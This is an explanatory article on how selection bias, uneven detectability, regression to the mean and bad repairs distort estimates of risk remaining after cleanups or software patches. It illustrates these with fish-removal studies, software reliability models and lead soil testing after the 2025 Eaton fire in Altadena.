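# Sampling bias in estimates of the risk that remains after a cleanup or patch, or from volunteered data

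## What is residual risk, and what must a sample do to measure it?

Residual risk is the hazard that remains after a cleanup, repair or patch, whether or not anyone has found it. Lead can remain in a garden after contractors have replaced the topsoil, and a security flaw can remain in a program after its developers have patched it. Nobody can test every handful of soil or every possible program input, so people estimate the remaining risk from a sample. Inspectors may return to test selected places, or residents, customers or users may volunteer measurements and complaints, as residents of Flint, Michigan, did with their tap water.

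Selection bias is the error that arises when a unit's chance of getting into the data is related to how much hazard it contains. If the worst places are the hardest to reach, or their owners are the least willing to let inspectors in, the estimate is too low. If people report mainly when something has gone wrong, the estimate can be too high.

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, in its terminology entry *Residual risk* (2017), defines the term as the disaster risk that remains "in unmanaged form" even when effective measures are in place. A wider definition that includes the risk left by a failed fix is more useful after a cleanup or patch, because nobody yet knows whether the measure was effective. Remediation is any action meant to remove a known hazard, such as replacing soil or pipes, patching software or retraining a model. It need not aim to remove all the risk. For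 example, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in its 2005 soil guidance, expects a successful cleanup to eliminate unacceptably high risks from potential exposure, which allows some contamination to stay in the ground.

A broken glass in a kitchen illustrates the remaining terms. Sweeping the floor is the remediation, and the splinters that the broom missed are the residual risk. To check the result, someone inspects some of the tiles. The sampling frame is the list of units from which a sample could come, here the tiles in the open but not those under the refrigerator. A tile's selection probability is its chance of ending up in the data, which is high beside the table where the glass broke, low in the far corner and zero under the refrigerator. If the household instead waits to hear from people who step on splinters, the complaints are a self-selected sample, meaning data from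 people who decided for themselves whether to submit it. People in shoes have nothing to report, and people who step on no glass don't report that either.

A sample can support an unbiased estimate only if every unit in the population has a known selection probability greater than zero. The probabilities need not be equal. Horvitz and Thompson set out this condition in 1952, and *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) restates it. The tiles under the refrigerator fail the condition because their probability is zero, and the complaints fail it because nobody knows their probabilities.

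### Average level, exceedance rate and the chance of a serious failure

"The site is now safe" can be a claim about the average level of the hazard, the exceedance rate (the share of units whose measured level is above a stated limit), or the chance of at least one serious failure. People often shift from one meaning to another. EPA's 1989 manual *Methods for Evaluating the Attainment of Cleanup Standards* makes similar distinctions: a cleanup standard may apply to the average condition of the soil, to a value that the soil should rarely exceed, or to small hot spots that inspectors should find if they exist.

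The manual gives the example of a site with a fairly clean open field and a waste pile that covers a quarter of the ground. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field holds 50 parts per million of lead, the pile holds 1,000, and the limit is 400. Three figures then correctly describe the site. Its average is 287.5, which is under the limit. Its exceedance rate is 25%. If ten families each dig a vegetable bed at a random spot, the chance that at least one of them digs into the pile is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%.

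The figure to use depends on the kind of harm. EPA recommends the average for chronic or carcinogenic effects, where long-term exposure matters, and a high percentile for acute or worst-case effects. The average also takes fewer samples to estimate with the same confidence. But widening the boundary to include clean land lowers both the average and the exceedance rate, so the manual recommends judging the pile and the field separately. The chance of at least one failure grows with the number of exposures. With a failure rate of one in a thousand, that chance is about 63% over a thousand independent uses.

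### The covariance identity

A short piece of algebra shows how selection distorts an average. Take a population of N units (sites, homes, program inputs). Let Y be the hazard in a unit, and let R equal 1 if the unit is in the sample and 0 if it is not. Y can be a concentration. It can also be a simple marker, 1 for a unit above the limit and 0 for any other, and then the average of Y is the exceedance rate. Write E[ ] for an average over all N units. The hazard in the sampled units adds up to N × E[RY], and the number of sampled units is N × E[R], so

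sample mean = E[RY] / E[R]

Subtracting the true mean, E[Y], gives

sample mean − true mean = (E[RY] − E[R] × E[Y]) / E[R] = Cov(R, Y) / E[R]

The covariance, Cov(R, Y), is positive if hazardous units are over-represented in the sample and negative if they are under-represented, so its sign gives the direction of the error. As Meng stressed in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), the identity requires no statistical assumptions and holds exactly for any sample, however it was obtained. Before sampling, R is unknown, so each unit's selection probability takes its place. The formula then gives the expected error only approximately, because the expected value of a ratio differs slightly from the ratio of the expected values. Bethlehem uses this approximate form for web surveys.

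In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sites, 100 are hazardous, so the true rate is 10%. The table compares two surveys of these sites that differ only in whether the hazardous or the non-hazardous sites are harder to get into.

| | Hazardous sites under-sampled | Hazardous sites over-sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Selection probability, 100 hazardous sites | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Selection probability, 900 other sites | 0.2 | 0.1 |
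| Expected hazardous sites in the sample | 10 | 20 |
| Expected other sites in the sample | 180 | 90 |
| Hazardous share of the sample | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| Cov(R, Y) / E[R] | −0.009 / 0.19 = −4.7 points | 0.009 / 0.11 = +8.2 points |

In the under-sampled case, the survey finds about half the true rate, although every measurement in it is accurate. Inspectors usually do not know each site's selection probability. If they did, they could correct the estimate by counting each hazardous site in the sample ten times and every other site five times, which would give the true totals of 100 hazardous sites and 900 others.

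Sampling after a fix and collecting volunteered data are two cases of this problem. Inspectors, access and habit determine R after a fix, and the people who hold the data determine it when data are volunteered. In both cases the error is Cov(R, Y) / E[R], and Bethlehem notes that the same formula covers a properly drawn random sample in which some people refuse to answer.

### Why a larger sample does not help

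Random error is the scatter that would appear if the inspectors repeated the same survey many times, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Bias is the part of the error that stays the same in every repetition. In the under-sampled case, doubling both selection probabilities doubles the sample but leaves the expected share at 5.3%.

The usual 95% confidence interval accounts only for random error. With 190 sites, it runs from about 2.1% to 8.4%, which already excludes the true value. With 19,000 sites in the same proportions, it narrows to between 4.9% and 5.6%. The larger sample makes the inspectors more confident in the same wrong answer, an effect Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

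Meng also rewrites the error as a product of three terms: the correlation between R and Y, the square root of (1 − f)/f, where f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and the standard deviation of Y. The formula includes the fraction sampled but not the raw number of observations, so a larger sample reliably helps only when it approaches a full census. In the example, the correlation is about −0.08, which most people would call negligible, but it makes the samples of 190 and 19,000 sites each about as informative as 40 sites chosen at random. For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between reporting a vote for Donald Trump and being in a large survey. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people would be about as accurate as those from a random sample of 400.

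Bethlehem gives similar evidence from the 2006 Dutch election. Three statistically adjusted polls from self-recruited web panels missed the result by an average of 1.3 to 2.0 seats per party, while a random sample of 2,600 people from the population register missed by 0.36. This is one election, and the register survey also used face-to-face interviews, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of selection. His other example, an online vote for a Dutch book prize in 2005, is easier to interpret. More than 90,000 people voted, and 72% chose a new Bible translation that was not among the nominees, after Bible societies and a Christian broadcaster had campaigned for it.

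Every unit in the sample has R = 1, so we cannot tell from the sample alone how R and Y are related. Meng could calculate the correlation because he had the true vote from the election. *Big data, big problems* (2021) describes how Bradley and colleagues similarly measured the defect in several large COVID-19 surveys by comparing them with official vaccination records. A cleaned site rarely has a second, complete record to compare with the sample.

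The identity has two limits that matter for residual risk. It applies to averages, including exceedance rates, but is little help in assessing the single worst unit; Meng describes the equivalent for a population's maximum as an open problem. It also assumes that each recorded value is correct, but an inspection can miss a hazard, and differences in how easily hazards are detected add a separate error.

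### Missing at random and missing not at random

The values of units outside the sample are missing, so the theory of missing data applies. *Concepts in incomplete data*, a section of Stef van Buuren's textbook, treats random sampling, refusal and self-selection within this one framework. In the simplest case, data are missing completely at random, which means that every unit has the same chance of being missing. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, from the same book, gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries run out.

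Data are missing at random when the chance that a value is missing differs between groups the investigator can identify but is the same for everyone within a group. Data are missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after the investigator allows for known characteristics. In Van Buuren's example, some of the heavier children in a growth study refuse to be weighed. The study then underestimates obesity, even if it compares boys only with boys and girls only with girls.

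Whether an estimate can be corrected depends on this difference. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 sites lie beside an old smelter and 80 of those are hazardous, as are 20 of the 800 elsewhere. Inspectors test 10 sites near the smelter and find 4 hazardous, then test 160 elsewhere and find another 4. The raw share is 8 in 170, or 4.7%. If the inspectors know that a fifth of all sites are near the smelter, they can weight each area's rate by its share of sites and get the true figure, 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%. This works because the data are missing at random given location.

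Now suppose that owners near the smelter who suspect contamination are more likely to refuse inspection, so that only 2 of the 10 sites tested there are hazardous. The same calculation gives 6%. Nothing in the results distinguishes this survey from an unbiased one in a cleaner town. As *Concepts in incomplete data* explains, no test on the data can separate the two conditions, because such a test would need the missing values. An investigator has to argue for the assumption from knowledge of how the data arose, or check it against outside measurements.

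Statisticians have used "missing at random" to mean different things. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that Donald Rubin's 1976 definition concerns only the pattern of gaps that occurred, while most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. Heitjan and Diggle once disagreed in print about a hypothetical dataset with no gaps, which counts as missing at random under Rubin's definition but can fail under the broader one. The broader definition is the relevant one for judging a sampling procedure, because the worry is about what the procedure tends to miss.

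Choosing sample locations at random does not rule out bias. EPA warns that a high concentration of a contaminant can interfere with the laboratory analysis, so that the affected samples fail quality control and are dropped from the data. The results would then leave out the most contaminated soil.

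## Why can a second search find little when much remains?

Inspectors can walk past a hazard without noticing it, and a tester can run a faulty program without triggering the fault. Detectability is the chance that one round of inspection or testing finds a given hazard that is present. If all hazards had the same detectability, the drop in finds from one search to the next would show how many remain. But a second search can also find little because the first one removed the hazards that were easiest to find, or because inspectors went back only to the places that workers had repaired. Readings can fall because the first ones were high by chance, and a repair can create a new hazard somewhere the inspectors don't look.

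### The easy hazards go first

Suppose a site contains 100 hazards. Fifty have a detectability of 0.8, like drums standing in the open, and fifty have a detectability of 0.1, like drums hidden in a thicket. Inspectors search the whole site twice with equal effort and remove whatever they find. The table gives expected numbers, so some are fractions.

| | Easy hazards | Hard hazards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
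| Present at the start | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Removed in the first search | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Remaining | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Removed in the second search | 8 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Remaining | 2 | 40.5 | 42.5 |

The second search finds 72% less than the first, partly because the remaining hazards are harder to find. This drop makes the site look nearly clean even though much remains. Hard-to-find hazards make up half of the total at the start and 95% of those left after two searches. The average detectability of the remaining hazards falls from 0.45 before the first search to 0.23 before the second and 0.13 after it.

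Biologists who count fish use a formula called the removal estimate to estimate the total from such a drop. If the first search finds c₁ and the second finds c₂, the estimated number present at the start is c₁² / (c₁ − c₂). Here that is 45² / 32.5, or about 62. The inspectors have already removed 57.5, so they would conclude that about 5 hazards remain, when the true number is 42.5.

With equal detectability the formula would have been right. If N hazards all have detectability p, the first search finds Np and leaves N(1 − p), and the second finds Np(1 − p). The difference between the two counts is Np², so

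c₁² / (c₁ − c₂) = N²p² / Np² = N

If p were 0.45 for every hazard, the searches would find 45 and 24.75, and the estimate would be 100. In the mixed case the first count is the same, but the second is lower because the survivors are hard to find. The formula gives a lower estimate of the number of survivors when the second count is lower, whatever the reason.

If detectability varies, averages over the hazards replace p and p², and the estimate becomes

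N × E[p]² / E[p²] = N / (1 + CV²)

where CV is the standard deviation of the detectabilities divided by their mean. The divisor is never below 1, so, apart from random error, variation in detectability always makes the estimate too low. Hazards that the search cannot find at all have no effect on either count. If the site also held 1,000 drums with a detectability of zero, the estimate would still be 62.

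A third search would give only a weak warning. On average it would find 5.65 hazards, while someone who assumed equal detectability would predict about 3.5 from the first two counts. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of about two.

### When capture–recapture gives only a lower bound

Capture–recapture estimates the total number of hazards without removing any between searches. Two inspectors search the site independently and mark what they find. If they find n₁ and n₂ hazards, and m of these were found by both, the estimated total is n₁n₂ / m. The formula uses m / n₁, the share of the first inspector's finds that the second also found, as an estimate of the share of all hazards that the second found.

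This too requires every hazard to be equally easy to find. In the example, each inspector finds 45 hazards, and they have 32.5 in common, nearly all easy ones. The estimate is again about 62, because the algebra is the same as for removal.

The statistician Anne Chao showed in the 1980s that repeated searches still give a lower bound when detectability varies. If f₁ hazards turn up in exactly one of t searches and f₂ turn up in exactly two, the expected number that nobody has found is at least

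((t − 1) / t) × f₁² / (2f₂)

With two searches of the example site, the bound on the total is the same 62. With four, the inspectors would expect to find 67 different hazards, 15.9 of them once and 10.1 twice, which raises the bound to about 76. It is still well short of 100. (Good–Turing estimates also use the number of things seen once, but to estimate the chance that the next test shows something new.)

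The bound allows some hazards to be harder to find than others, but each must be equally easy to find in every search, and finding it once must not change the chance of finding it again. The bound applies to expected counts, so in a small sample the estimate can exceed the true number by chance. The estimate can also be too high if the second inspector avoids places the first has marked, because fewer hazards are then found twice. It falls further below the true number if both inspectors skip the same crawl space.

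### Tests on fish populations of known size

Biologists can test removal estimates directly by putting a known number of marked fish in a stream. In electrofishing, they stun fish with an electric current, net and count them, and then make another pass. The removal estimate assumes that no fish enter or leave, that all are equally catchable, and that effort and catchability stay constant between passes (Hanks et al., 2018).

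Peterson, Thurow and Guzevich (2004), in *An Evaluation of Multipass Electrofishing for Estimating the Abundance of Stream-Dwelling Salmonids*, tested the method at 43 stream sites in Idaho and Montana. They closed off about 100 metres of stream with nets, caught trout, clipped a fin on each and put the fish back. One to three days later they made three to five removal passes. They measured the true catch efficiency as the share of marked fish they caught again, and compared it with the efficiency implied by the removal estimate.

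The first pass caught an average of 28% of the marked fish, and efficiency then fell by an average factor of 1.71 with each further pass. For bull trout, the removal estimates implied that three passes had caught 86% of the fish, while the estimate based on marked fish was about 40%. Out of every 100 bull trout, the biologists caught about 40 and would have estimated that 6 or 7 remained, when about 60 did.

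The paper's summary gives the average underestimate as 88%, meaning that the true number exceeded the estimate by 88%. The estimate was therefore about 47% below the true number. Earlier tests with known numbers of fish had found underestimates of 13% to 52.5%.

The marked fish are an imperfect standard for comparison. The same equipment had already caught them once, so they may have been easier to catch than the others. If so, the true underestimate was larger. They may instead have become warier, although Peterson and colleagues found no detectable effect of marking and handling after a day's recovery. Only an estimated 4.9% of fish escaped through the nets, even after three days.

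Why efficiency fell is less clear. It fell by similar factors in both trout species and in different sizes of fish, so Peterson and colleagues suspect that the fish reacted to the current by hiding under banks and among stones. Lead in soil can't react this way, but average detectability can also fall because the easiest hazards to find are removed first. In the example of the 100 hazards, this alone cuts it by factors of 2.0 and then 1.7, close to the falls in the streams. The stream study therefore shows that falling detectability can badly distort a removal estimate, but not how much of the fall came from removing the easily caught fish first and how much from the fish's behaviour.

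The problem was hard to detect from the catches. A standard test of whether the removal model fitted the data found a poor fit for only 12% of the bull trout estimates and 22% of those for cutthroat trout, the other species in the study. For sites with at least four passes, the biologists used a more flexible model that allows catchability to change, but its estimates were also too low. More passes reduce the error only slowly. In one simulation, where efficiency fell from 35% to 25%, then 15%, and then stayed at 5%, the estimate was still 25% too low on average after ten passes.

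Overestimating detectability also leads people to search too little. For the smallest bull trout, the removal estimates implied that three passes caught 93% of the fish, but the measured figure was 19.5%. Peterson and colleagues calculated how many stretches of stream a biologist would have to sample for a 95% chance of detecting the fish at a density of one per two stretches. They got 7 with the inflated figure and 31 with the measured one. A biologist who stopped at 7 could easily conclude, wrongly, that the fish were absent.

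### The same dispute in software

The Jelinski–Moranda model of 1972, one of the first models of software reliability, makes a similar assumption of equal detectability. It supposes that a program starts with N faults, that each adds the same amount, φ, to the failure rate, and that developers remove one fault after every failure. After n repairs the failure rate is

(N − n) × φ

As the faults run out, the gaps between failures grow longer, just as catches shrink when fish run out. An analyst fits N and φ to the observed gaps and estimates that N − n faults remain.

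*Stochastic Reliability-Growth* (Littlewood, 1981) challenged the assumption that all faults contribute equally to a program's failure rate. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so early repairs improve a program more than later ones. An analyst who assumes equal faults will expect the rapid early improvement to continue and think the program is closer to perfect than it is.

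In *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, Littlewood and Sofer tried the original Jelinski-Moranda model on failure records that John Musa of Bell Labs had published. For one program, the model's best estimate was that no faults remained after the 25th failure, and it was still zero after every failure up to the 38th. The same thing happened with another program between the 76th and 99th failures. In almost every set of records they analysed, the model predicted better reliability than the program achieved.

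Some of this error came from how analysts fitted the model. Littlewood and Sofer devised a Bayesian version that kept the assumption of equal faults. It predicted better for every program, but most of the predictions were still too optimistic. They attributed the remaining optimism to the assumption and tested this explanation. If early repairs help most, a straight line fitted to the failure rate should start lower and slope less steeply as more failures come in. They found this pattern in all the Musa records they analysed and knew of no other explanation for it.

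In 1984, Edward Adams analyzed design errors that customers had reported in IBM software between 1975 and 1980. About a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time, according to *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). One such fault would cause about one failure a year across 5,000 machines, so a developer with a few test machines would almost certainly miss it.

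Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, describes the same third as a share of customers' reports rather than of faults, and infers that statistical testing can find only the faults behind about two-thirds of failures. The difference matters because a third of the faults could cause a tiny share of the failures. Treating the third as a share of faults fits better with Adams's conclusion that most of the benefit of preventive repairs comes from relatively few high-rate defects found early.

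Testing therefore brings diminishing returns. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a command and control system's estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th and 130th failures. This 3.6-fold improvement took nearly twelve times as much total testing.

### Hazards that are hard to find may still be dangerous

A fault that almost never causes a failure may not matter much. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, turn this into a limit on the danger that remains. A fault that causes failures at rate λ has a probability of e^(−λt) of escaping notice for a time t. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after that time is

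λ × e^(−λt)

A fault's expected contribution to the remaining failure rate is small if the fault is frequent, because developers have probably removed it, and also small if it is rare, because it seldom causes a failure. The contribution is largest, at 1/(et), when the fault's failure rate λ is 1/t, where t is the time the program has run. N faults therefore contribute at most N/(et) in total. If a program starts with 100 faults and runs for 1,000 hours while developers repair every fault that appears, the remaining faults can be expected to cause at most about one failure every 27 hours, whatever the mix of frequent and rare faults.

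The argument works because the same process finds the faults and causes the harm. It assumes that people keep using the program in the same way, so a fault that rarely appeared in the past will rarely appear in the future. The argument fails for a contaminated crawl space that a child can get into but inspectors cannot, because the child could be heavily exposed to contamination that inspectors are unlikely to find.

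Past failures can be a poor guide to future ones in software too. Bishop and Bloomfield compared their limit with records from a telephone switch and found that the switch sometimes failed more often than expected after long use. They suggest that newly installed switches had different settings or patterns of use, which triggered faults that earlier customers had not met. Faults that rarely appear can also matter in large numbers. *Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software* describes errors that each have a low probability but together often cause a significant rate of failure. For example, 10,000 faults that each appear once in 5,000 years would cause two failures a year on a single machine.

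### Rechecks miss the places that nobody flagged

Suppose 100 of a town's 1,000 gardens are contaminated, and a first survey finds 60 of them. Contractors treat all 60 but fail to clean one. Inspectors return to those 60 gardens and find the one that is still contaminated, a rate of 1.7%. That rate correctly measures the contractors' work, but the town still has 41 contaminated gardens, because the first survey missed 40 among the other 940.

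The recheck covers only the 60 cleaned gardens, so more tests there would reveal nothing about the unflagged ones.

The results of the first search can also steer later searches away from the remaining hazard. In the trout study, the removal method overestimated its efficiency most for bull trout in streams that were wider, deeper or had more undercut banks. Peterson and colleagues warn that a biologist who relied on these estimates could conclude that undercut banks are unimportant to bull trout, or even bad for them. Inspectors make the same mistake if they choose where to look next by how many hazards they found in each place before.

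### High readings tend to fall on their own

A measurement combines the true level with some random error. Places with very high readings are more likely than others to have had an upward error, and a second reading will probably not repeat it. This is called regression to the mean, and it happens even if nobody has fixed anything.

In an extreme case, 1,000 lots all contain 350 parts per million of lead, the limit is 400, and the measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50. About 159 lots will read above the limit, with an average reading of about 426. If inspectors retest those lots without touching the soil, the average will be about 350 and 84% of the lots will pass, which a contractor who had done nothing could claim as a success rate.

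Real lots differ from one another, so the drop is usually smaller. If readings are roughly normal and r is the correlation between two readings of the same unchanged lots, then

expected second reading = mean + r × (first reading − mean)

If the mean is 300 and the correlation between the two measurements is 0.6, a lot that first measures 600 will measure 480 on average the second time. A cleanup that removed no lead would therefore appear to have removed a fifth of it.

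The second reading is still a fair measure of the lot, so regression to the mean doesn't by itself hide hazard there. But people are wrong to credit the cleanup with the whole drop, and then to assume that it worked equally well in places nobody retested. A lot can also pass by chance. With the same measurement error, a lot that really contains 430 parts per million has a 27% chance of reading below 400, and inspectors who retest only the failures won't correct that result.

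### A repair can add or move hazard

A repair can also create the hazard that a recheck misses. Digging out contaminated soil can spread dust to the garden next door, and a change to one part of a program can break another. The University of St Andrews' *Reliability growth models* notes that a new release of a program is sometimes less reliable than the old one. Jones's *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods* gives 7% as the US average for "bad fixes", but does not show the data behind it.

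In an experiment on three programs with 31 known faults in total, Bishop and Bloomfield found that most failures came no sooner than their limit predicted. One came far sooner because an earlier correction had introduced a new fault. That fault had little effect on later reliability, and they argue that faults introduced by corrections generally have little effect in the long run, because users eventually run into them and developers remove them too.

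That is little comfort if the first failure could kill someone. Littlewood and Strigini point out that most reliability models assume perfect repairs or average out short-term setbacks, while the harm from a bad repair has no upper limit. They argue that after a repair, developers cannot be confident that the program is even as reliable as it was before the last failure. Developers would first need high confidence that the repair had introduced no new fault, and the only way to get that seems to be running the program for a long time without seeing a failure that the repair caused.

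## What have soil tests found after official cleanups?

Soil tests in Altadena, California, and Omaha, Nebraska, have found lead above official limits on properties that the government had already cleaned. The published rates are easy to misread because they depend on the limit used, the part of the property tested and how the soil was collected.

### The Eaton fire cleanup

The Eaton fire destroyed more than 9,400 buildings in and around Altadena, near Los Angeles, in January 2025. Over 70% of the area's houses were built before 1979, when lead paint was common. On most of the burned lots, the US Army Corps of Engineers removed the debris and up to six inches of soil beneath it.

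After earlier fires in California, contractors tested the soil at this stage and removed more where it failed the tests. This time the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) refused for nearly a year to pay for tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FEMA to pay for lead testing at 100 homes*. Federal officials said removing the ash and a layer of soil was enough, and that any remaining contamination probably came from decades of traffic and industry.

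Whelton, Mohanty and colleagues (2025) told California's governor in *Urgent Community Concern Over Parcel Soil Testing After Wildfire* that 16% to 32% of lots had failed soil tests after debris removal in earlier fires. The Army Corps had expected about 20% of lots to fail after the 2023 fire on Maui.

Reporters then did some of the testing themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *What the fires left behind in the soil of Los Angeles homeowners* describes tests for 17 toxic metals, in which 2 of 10 cleared lots in the Eaton area exceeded California's limits. One had 290 milligrams of lead per kilogram of soil (mg/kg), against a state limit of 80. Ten lots are too few for a precise estimate of the whole area, since even a random sample with this result would give a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56% for the share of lots over the limits. But the results do show that scraping away six inches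 of soil does not always work.

Los Angeles County hired the consultancy Roux to test soil for 35 contaminants at more than 800 properties in and around the areas burned by the simultaneous Eaton and Palisades fires, as Roux's *Final Report* (2025) describes. LAist's *Lead levels in soil exceeded state standards in Eaton Fire burn zone* reports that lead exceeded 80 mg/kg in 20% of samples from cleared lots in the Eaton area and in 38% of samples from homes that had survived the fire.

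FEMA changed its position in January 2026, and EPA (2026) announced that it would use FEMA's money to test 100 lots chosen at random from about 5,600 where a home had burned down and the Army Corps had overseen the cleanup. At each lot, crews took surface soil from 30 points within the footprint of the main house and mixed it into a composite sample, which a laboratory measures once to get the average of the points. They repeated this about six inches down.

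In May, EPA (2026) reported that 95 of the 100 lots were below the federal screening level of 200 mg/kg at the surface and 98 were below it at depth. The median was 31 mg/kg at the surface and 21 mg/kg at depth. EPA said this confirmed that the cleanup had succeeded. But the Los Angeles Times reviewed the unpublished report and found that 17 lots exceeded California's limit, with a highest reading of 705 mg/kg.

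### What 5 lots in 100 implies for the other 5,500

EPA chose the lots at random, so the results can reasonably be scaled up to all 5,600. Five of the 100 sampled lots were above the federal limit at the surface, which implies about 280 lots in total (95% confidence interval roughly 90 to 630). Seventeen were above California's limit, which implies about 950 (roughly 570 to 1,450).

Andrew Whelton, the Purdue University engineer who led the letter to the governor, told CBS News that EPA planned to test a very small and unrepresentative number of homes (*EPA to test soil at 100 properties in Eaton Fire burn scar*). The small number explains the wide intervals but doesn't make the sample unrepresentative. A random sample of 100 lots would be about as accurate even if the area contained 56,000 lots.

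A better reason for doubt is that owners could refuse testing. EPA called the sampling voluntary. According to NBC News Clone's *Los Angeles-area wildfires left lead in soil*, a reworded copy of an NBC News report, EPA chose properties at random and then tested those where residents agreed and access was feasible. EPA's announcement of the results doesn't give the number of refusals. Suppose EPA had approached 150 owners to get its 100 lots, and 10 of the 50 untested lots were above the federal limit. The true rate among the 150 would then be 10%, twice the reported rate. The reported rate could also be too high if worried owners were more likely to accept a free test.

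The same copy quotes Michael Montgomery, the EPA official in charge of the testing, as claiming 95% confidence that the cleaned areas were below both the federal and the California limits. This can't be true of every lot, because 17 of the tested lots were above California's limit. It could be true of the average across the burn zone, which is a different claim and of little use to the owner of a lot at 705. (The copy gives a median at depth of 43 mg/kg where EPA gives 21, so its details need some caution.)

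### The choice of limit

EPA's 95% success rate and the newspaper's "nearly one in five" failures come from the same 100 lots. They differ mostly because EPA used a cutoff of 200 mg/kg and the newspaper used 80 mg/kg.

The California Environmental Protection Agency (CalEPA) explained the lower limit in its reply to Whelton and colleagues. If a child swallows a tenth of a gram a day of soil containing 80 mg/kg of lead, the child's blood lead could rise by 1 microgram per decilitre, which could lower IQ by up to one point. EPA also describes its limit of 200 mg/kg as protective of children. More sampling can't settle this disagreement, which is about how much harm is acceptable.

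CalEPA also pointed out that Los Angeles soil contained a lot of lead before the fire. An earlier study of 600 samples from urban parts of the county found an average of 180 mg/kg. A property that tests above 80 mg/kg is therefore weak evidence that the Army Corps did its job badly. But old lead from petrol harms a child just as much as new lead from ash, so it still counts toward the residual risk.

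By California's limit, the Eaton cleanup did about as well as the first scrape did after earlier fires. Its 17% failure rate is near the bottom of the 16% to 32% range for those fires, although the earlier rates counted failures for any of several metals. After the earlier fires, contractors returned to the lots that failed, whereas after the Eaton fire, EPA sent owners of lots above the federal limit their test results and recommendations from the county health department.

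The county has since provided some of the missing follow-up. In July 2026 it approved $1 million to remove lead-contaminated soil, giving priority to standing homes where pregnant women or children under six live, according to CBS News' *LA County approves $1 million for Eaton Fire lead-contaminated soil removal*. MyNewsLA's *LA County Launches $1 Million Eaton Fire Soil Cleanup Program* (2026) reported the start of the pilot in October.

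### One metal, under one building

EPA tested only for lead because the county's study had found no other fire-related contaminant of concern throughout the Eaton area. That argument is reasonable for the area as a whole but weaker for a single lot, which might have contained a shed full of treated wood or old pesticides. Whelton objects that California normally tests for 17 metals after a fire. The Los Angeles Times found elevated arsenic and mercury as well as lead when it tested the yards of surviving homes. Since 17 of the lots EPA tested failed for lead, at least that many would fail if other metals were counted too.

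EPA's crews sampled only the ground under the main house, and this restriction probably matters more. If the owner rebuilds in the same place, concrete will cover much of that ground, and children will play on the untested part of the lot. The Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *Public Health Releases Final Findings of Soil Testing in Fire-Impacted Areas* (2025) notes that cleared lots could still exceed the limits, both where the Army Corps had removed soil and where it had not.

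The cleanup may also have moved some of the contamination out of the footprint. The Los Angeles Times obtained reports in which federal inspectors described workers spraying contaminated pool water on properties and mixing clean soil with contaminated soil. One inspector reported that an official of the main contractor ordered a crew to dump ash on a neighbouring property. The Army Corps said it had corrected every deficiency its inspectors logged, but gave no details. If ash was dumped next door, samples from under the house can't show whether the Corps corrected the problem.

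EPA's sampling frame also excluded surviving homes and privately cleared lots. In the county's figures, lead above 80 mg/kg appears to have been more common at surviving homes than on cleared lots, so a low failure rate on the cleared lots would not mean that little lead remains across Altadena.

### Composite samples and hot spots

EPA argues that mixing soil from 30 points gives a reliable average for the lot and represents it better than a few separate samples would. Whelton responds that you take many samples and mix them if you don't want to find a high number.

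Suppose that 29 of the 30 points contain 30 mg/kg of lead and one contains 3,000. The composite reads

(29 × 30 + 3,000) / 30 = 129

so the lot passes the federal limit even though one point is at 15 times that limit. It fails California's limit, which is low enough to catch this hot spot despite the mixing. The table shows what other ways of testing the same 30 points would find.

| Method | Lead found (mg/kg) | Above 200? |
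|---|---|---|
| Mix all 30 points | 129 | No |
| Divide them into six zones of five and mix each zone separately | 624 in one zone, 30 in the others | Yes |
| Pick five points at random and test each separately | 3,000 at one point if it includes the hot spot, otherwise 30 at all five | Only 1 time in 6 |

EPA's argument works well against the last method, which usually misses the hot spot and makes the lot look cleaner than the composite does, but Whelton and colleagues don't recommend that method. The procedure in their letter also involves mixing soil in a bucket, separately for each zone of the burned area, and taking more samples where the area is larger. They disagree with EPA about how much ground one composite should cover.

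The average of a composite sample determines the maximum concentration any one portion could have had. If 30 equal portions average 31 mg/kg, the median for the surface, no portion can have contained more than 30 × 31 = 930 mg/kg. For a lot that barely passed at 199 mg/kg, the maximum is almost 6,000 mg/kg. If a lot averages 705 mg/kg, the average itself is too high, and some of its soil must be at least that contaminated.

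Whether the average is the right figure depends on how people use the land. In the example, a child who plays all over the lot swallows soil with about 129 mg/kg, while one who digs every day in the same highly contaminated corner swallows soil with 3,000 mg/kg.

Mixing also makes EPA's 17% of lots hard to compare with the county's 20% of samples. If every lot resembled the one in the example, every composite would exceed 80 mg/kg, but only 1 in 30 single-point samples would. Whelton and colleagues cite another county figure that allows a fairer comparison, 27% of cleared properties above 80 mg/kg. CalEPA mentions 30 cleared parcels in the county's study, and 27% of those would be 8. With so few parcels, the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 46%, which includes EPA's 17%.

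### The residents' survey with 96% "positive"

In autumn 2025 a group called Eaton Fire Residents United announced that 96% of homes still tested positive for lead after remediation. The group had collected professional test reports on dust from floors, windowsills and other surfaces inside houses that were still standing (Maccalla, Potelle and Fanning, 2025, *Indoor Fire Contamination Results*). Private companies had cleaned 78% of these houses and the residents had cleaned the rest. HeySoCal's *Eaton Fire survivors report toxins remain after soil, debris removal* presented the figure as a finding about the government's soil removal and called the survey a "soil analysis", though it included no soil samples.

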